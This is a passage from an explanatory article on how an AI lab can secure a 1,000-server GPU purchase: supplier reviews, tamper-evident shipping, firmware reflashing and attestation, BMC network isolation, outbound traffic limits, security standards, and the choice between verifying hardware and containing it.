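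Reviews may become easier to compare. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a separate list that reviewers can use with SAFE, so that a report confirms compliance with specific requirements. The program could also cover accelerators. Microsoft reported that AMD had prototyped a short report for its MI300X. A small buyer can read any published report for free, but probably can't persuade a maker to commission a new one.

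SAFE checks the maker's design and code, but not what happened to a particular server after the maker released the firmware.

### On the road

Numbered seals, a guard and a location tracker all make interdiction harder. Aksoy's suppliers copied Cisco's factory seals well enough to fool customers, so the OEM should send the seal numbers separately from the shipment. Someone who replaces a seal then has to copy its number as well. The seals should be on the crates as well as the servers' lids, since an attacker can break into a BMC without opening the case.

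An escort from the integrator to the data center protects against thieves and most people who would tamper with a parked truck. It doesn't help if the authorities stop the truck, or if someone altered the servers before loading. Boyens and colleagues recommend tracking the location of shipments, partly to prevent someone from diverting them and substituting counterfeits. A tracker would show an unexplained six-hour stop but not what happened during it. The lab should keep a list of the trackers it installed so that its staff can recognize one that somebody else added.

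Concealing who will receive the servers is harder. Boyens and colleagues suggest delivering critical parts to a central or third-party depot, so that the shipping papers don't reveal the user, and randomly switching between routes and delivery companies. This wouldn't hide 125 racks of eight servers each, but it could work for spare parts and for the few switches and management servers that control the cluster. But every depot also adds people who can touch the hardware.

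The OEM may already sell some of this. Supermicro has listed delivery services, traceability tracking and X-ray checks of motherboards among its supply chain measures. A buyer should ask what each measure includes and whether it can get the X-ray images of its own boards.

### The first week

New servers should start on a network with no route to the internet or to the rest of the lab. Software can then compare each server with its platform certificate, and each GPU's attested identity with the OEM's list. A script that works on one server should work on all of them, even with 8,000 GPUs. The comparison catches swapped parts, including new GPUs that someone replaced with used ones, but it doesn't catch altered firmware on a part that can't attest, or an added chip.

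The lab should then reinstall the firmware, to overwrite anything the integrator or a warehouse worker left there. It should download the image from the OEM over its own connection, not copy it from a drive in the crate. It should also get the image's hash through a different channel, because an intruder who replaced a file on the update site could also replace the hash published beside it.

Malware in the BMC can defeat this step by faking the update, as iLOBleed did on HPE servers. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can let an attacker persist in ways that are "difficult or even impossible to detect".

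A technician can use a programmer to write the image directly to the BMC's flash chip, without relying on the BMC. This also replaces the stored settings, some of which Moore found could run an attacker's code and survive a factory reset. If each server takes 20 minutes, though, all 1,000 would take two technicians about a month. The lab could do this for its management servers, then read the flash chips in 30 of the others and compare the code with the OEM's image. These steps wouldn't stop or detect a chip like the one Trammell Hudson proposed, because it changes the data after it leaves the flash.

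A signed report from a root of trust outside the BMC is a cheaper alternative for the remaining servers. The report helps only if it covers the BMC's whole operating system. On Supermicro's X13SEM-F, the startup check stopped at the bootloader, so it didn't cover the operating system.

The buyer can use the same 30 servers as the sample for physical inspection. A perfect inspection would have a 96% chance of finding an implant if one server in ten had one, but only a 3% chance if just one server in total did.

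Sampling can also test whether the accelerators' security features work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs with very valuable models, calls for three tests on a sample before the lab accepts delivery. The main server must be unable to read protected accelerator memory, attestation must produce valid proofs, and the accelerator must reject unsigned firmware. An engineer would need administrator access to the server and a deliberately altered firmware file, and should probably start with a spare GPU in case the file damages it. These tests can expose missing or disabled features, but they can't show that the chip has no hidden function.

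A lab without firmware engineers can buy software that does some of this work. Eclypsium's sales document *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises software that scans and verifies the firmware of GPUs and other accelerators. The lab should ask where the reference measurements come from, because a scanner that has none for a part can detect the part but can't verify its firmware.

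### Once the servers are running

The BMCs need their own network, with their own cables and switches. Each BMC should be able to reach only the administrators' gateway. If it could also reach the other 999 BMCs, an intruder who took over one could try the rest. This setup blocks attackers on the internet and most attackers on the lab's office network, but not someone who already controls a server's main operating system, because that person can often reach the BMC from inside the machine.

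Limits on outbound traffic can stop an implant from contacting its owner. The lab lists the few addresses that the servers need and blocks everything else. The beacon that the NSA installed in Syrian telecom equipment took months to make contact, so the limits have to stay in place for the life of the machine. An implant can still send data out by hiding it in permitted traffic or by using radio.

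Attestation is also worth repeating, because contractors and intruders can change firmware after the acceptance tests. Checking at every restart is practical, and checking Nvidia GPUs between training runs avoids interrupting the work. A server that fails attestation shouldn't get the key that decrypts the model weights.

Repairs can undo much of this. Parts in a cluster with 8,000 GPUs fail regularly, so replacements keep arriving for years, often in single parcels that are easier to intercept than a guarded truck. Boyens and colleagues treat maintenance as part of the supply chain and recommend buying spares from the OEM or, failing that, from distributors and resellers whose authorization the buyer has confirmed. They also suggest keeping a stock of critical parts. A lab could order that stock with the original servers, lock it up, and put each part through the arrival checks before using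 it.

The lab should control the tools technicians use too, since a contractor's laptop may have connected to many other companies' servers the day before. It can provide the laptop, give the technician a temporary account and send someone to watch. It should also record which parts fail and which batch they came from, because a cluster of early failures could reveal used GPUs that passed every identity check. Many customers discovered Aksoy's counterfeits only when the devices failed. These controls don't protect the lab from its own employees.

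The demands on a small buyer vary a lot. These are rough estimates for 1,000 servers:

| Measure | Bargaining power | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | None | One person for a few weeks |
| Terms on subcontractors and breach notice | A lot | A lawyer working with a hardware engineer |
| Published SAFE reports | None | An engineer for about a day per device |
| Seals, escorts and trackers | Little, if the lab pays | Someone to manage the shipments |
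| Identity checks | Some, to get the GPU lists | One or two engineers for a month |
| Rewriting flash chips and inspecting a sample | Permission to open the servers | Two technicians and an outside laboratory |
| Management network and outbound limits | None | A few network engineers, permanently |
| Repeated attestation | None, if the model supports it | An engineer to maintain it and investigate failures |
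| Control of repairs | Some, to get spares early | A storekeeper and escorts |

### What the official texts ask for

None of the main guidance yet requires a lab without US Defense Department work to check its servers this way. SP 800-161 (Boyens et al.) is written for US federal agencies, though other organizations may follow it voluntarily. It is the most useful guidance for writing a contract, but it covers everything from office software to telephone systems, so the lab has to work out what each recommendation means for a GPU server.

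The SL5 draft is much closer to a lab's situation. Its name comes from a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organization. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND mapped 38 ways to attack a lab and proposed five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading spy agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations.

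Thiergart and colleagues describe a level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public research. Such an attacker could alter one server in transit without much trouble. The task force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 security by 2028 or 2029, and says on its website that current best practice falls short.

The draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, and refers readers to SP 800-161 for the details. SP 800-161 recommends inspecting critical components but gives no sample size and no target for how many implants an inspection should find, so a lab could X-ray two boards and say it had followed both documents.

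A buyer of 1,000 servers can't follow some of the draft's recommendations. It recommends that labs negotiate security features with chip designers before the design is final, which takes years and a very large order. It also recommends using a variety of suppliers where feasible, but splitting the order between two OEMs might bring the same AMI firmware from both, and splitting it between Nvidia and AMD would double the engineering work. A small lab can afford to vary suppliers for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. The draft requires two of these in a row, from different manufacturers, so that one compromised device isn't enough to expose the traffic.

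The contributors listed in the draft include the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Rob Joyce, who in 2018 asked anyone with one of the altered boards Bloomberg had described to come forward. Being listed doesn't mean that they endorse every requirement, and nobody has to follow the draft.

Governments give little guidance on AI hardware. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated its advice on AI supply chains together with agencies, including the NSA, from seven other countries. In the version published by New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the hardware section takes up less than a page. It recommends treating AI hardware like any other technology, with signed firmware, verified startup and separate management networks. The advice is sound but not binding, and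 it doesn't cover sampling, shipping or attesting accelerators.

NIST's newest draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), covers threats to the BMC and UEFI but leaves the supply chain to a related project.

Section 1513 of the US defense act for 2026 is the only one of these texts with legal force. Congress enacted it on December 18, 2025, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the department's AI systems, covering risks such as counterfeit parts and tampering. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must protect them to a level similar to that of national security systems.

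Companies that develop or host AI for the department will have to comply once it changes its purchasing rules. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, a legal commentary, says the requirements would also become part of the department's existing contractor certification program. The act sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due in June 2026.

It isn't clear how far the rules will apply to server purchases. The act covers AI systems and "all associated components", but its examples are source code, weights, methods, data and evaluation software. The department could count servers as components or read the list as limited to software. Under the act, the Secretary must also weigh the harm from slowing AI development, which gives contractors an argument against expensive inspections. A lab that hopes for defense work would be sensible to keep its hardware records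 now, since it can't recreate a chain of custody later.

### Servers without a conventional BMC

A lab could avoid many BMC flaws by buying servers that don't have an ordinary BMC. Oxide, an American company that Frazelle co-founded, sells complete racks of such servers. A small microcontroller handles essential jobs such as managing power and temperature, and runs a compact operating system called Hubris, which Oxide wrote and published. A separate chip serves as the root of trust. Oxide also replaced the usual UEFI firmware with its own startup code, so the EDK II network boot flaw should not affect its servers.

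Oxide's servers do without the firmware that AMI supplies to many OEMs, and without IPMI and its password problem. Anyone can read Oxide's code, but far fewer companies use it than AMI's, so fewer people have a reason to look for flaws. Some parts are still closed. AMD's processors run AMD's own startup code, and in 2021 Oxide's engineers reported an undocumented function in the NXP chip they had chosen as their root of trust, which an attacker could have used to get around the chip's protections. They found it by examining the chip more closely than most buyers would.

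Open firmware also doesn't stop someone from adding a chip in a warehouse. Oxide designed its racks for general computing, not around eight-GPU boards, so they couldn't replace this lab's order. They would be suitable for managing the cluster, storing the encrypted weights or holding the keys. But the lab would depend on a young company for repairs and would have to adapt its software to Oxide's system.

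OpenBMC is the more realistic form of open firmware for GPU servers, because Nvidia and other makers already use versions of it. The lab should ask whether it can install its own build and keep the signing key. It would then need engineers to maintain that build for years, which few labs of this size could justify.

### Sharing inspections

Several labs that buy the same model could pool their inspections. Suppose four labs each bought 1,000 servers from a production run in which one in a hundred has an implant. A lab that inspected 30 of its own servers would have a 26% chance of finding an implant. If all four did so and shared the results, the chance that at least one would find an implant would be 70%.

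Pooling helps less if an attacker altered only one lab's servers, because the other three labs would find nothing wrong with theirs. But an inspector most needs a genuine board from outside the attacked delivery for comparison, and those three labs could supply one. Each lab could send the others photographs and X-rays of its boards, and investigate any difference that the OEM couldn't explain.

There doesn't seem to be a program like this for physical inspection. SAFE is the closest equivalent for firmware, and the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* presents it as a response to problems that device makers, users and reviewers share. The obstacles to a hardware version are mostly commercial. The labs compete with one another, their purchase contracts may forbid them to share images of the boards, and an OEM would want to hear about a suspicious part before its other customers did.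 An independent laboratory paid by several labs could address many of these obstacles.

### Verify the hardware or contain it?

A lab with a limited budget could spend some of it on finding altered servers, or it could assume that a few are compromised and build the network to limit the harm they can do. The argument for containment is strong because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. A limit on outbound traffic works the same way against an implant, a BMC flaw and a stolen password. Inspection finds only implants, which are much rarer in the public record than the other two, and it will probably miss a single altered server among 1,000.

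Thiergart and colleagues describe strict containment for their most protected systems. These have no connection to outside networks, and a hardware device limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. This limit should make theft impractically slow even if the attacker controls everything inside and nobody notices.

Whether this works depends on how much data the lab needs to send out. If a training cluster sends out 100 kilobytes of logs a second, an attacker using that entire allowance would need about 116 days to extract a terabyte of weights. If the cluster instead serves customers and sends out a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, the same terabyte could leave in under three days, and a compressed copy a quarter of the size in about 17 hours. The draft acknowledges that the cap depends on the model being much larger than the necessary output. A lab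 with many customers can't rely on the cap alone. It also has to detect theft, for example by comparing the volume leaving the cluster with the number of tokens that customers received.

Containment is weaker against sabotage. An implant can corrupt a training run or switch off servers on a set date without sending anything out. The lab can repeat some training steps on different machines and compare the results, though ordinary rounding differences will cause some mismatches. A hidden radio also bypasses the network. The draft requires shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, mainly because spies can extract information from a computer's stray signals. The shielding reduces a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion, so it should also block most radio implants, but shielding 125 racks would be a major expense.

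The best argument for verification is that containment needs some trustworthy hardware of its own. If someone has tampered with the firewall, the rate limiter or the server that releases the decryption keys, the limits may not exist. In a cluster of this size, perhaps 20 machines do these jobs. A lab can buy them from different suppliers, hide their destination, rewrite every flash chip and X-ray every board, but it couldn't do that for 1,000 GPU servers.

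Most labs of this size should therefore spend first on the management network and outbound limits, then on close inspection of the machines that enforce them. Automated identity and firmware checks on all the GPU servers come next, because they cost little after the first machine. Opening a sample of GPU servers comes last, though a lab that fears sabotage more than theft, or that must send out large amounts of data, has reason to give it higher priority.
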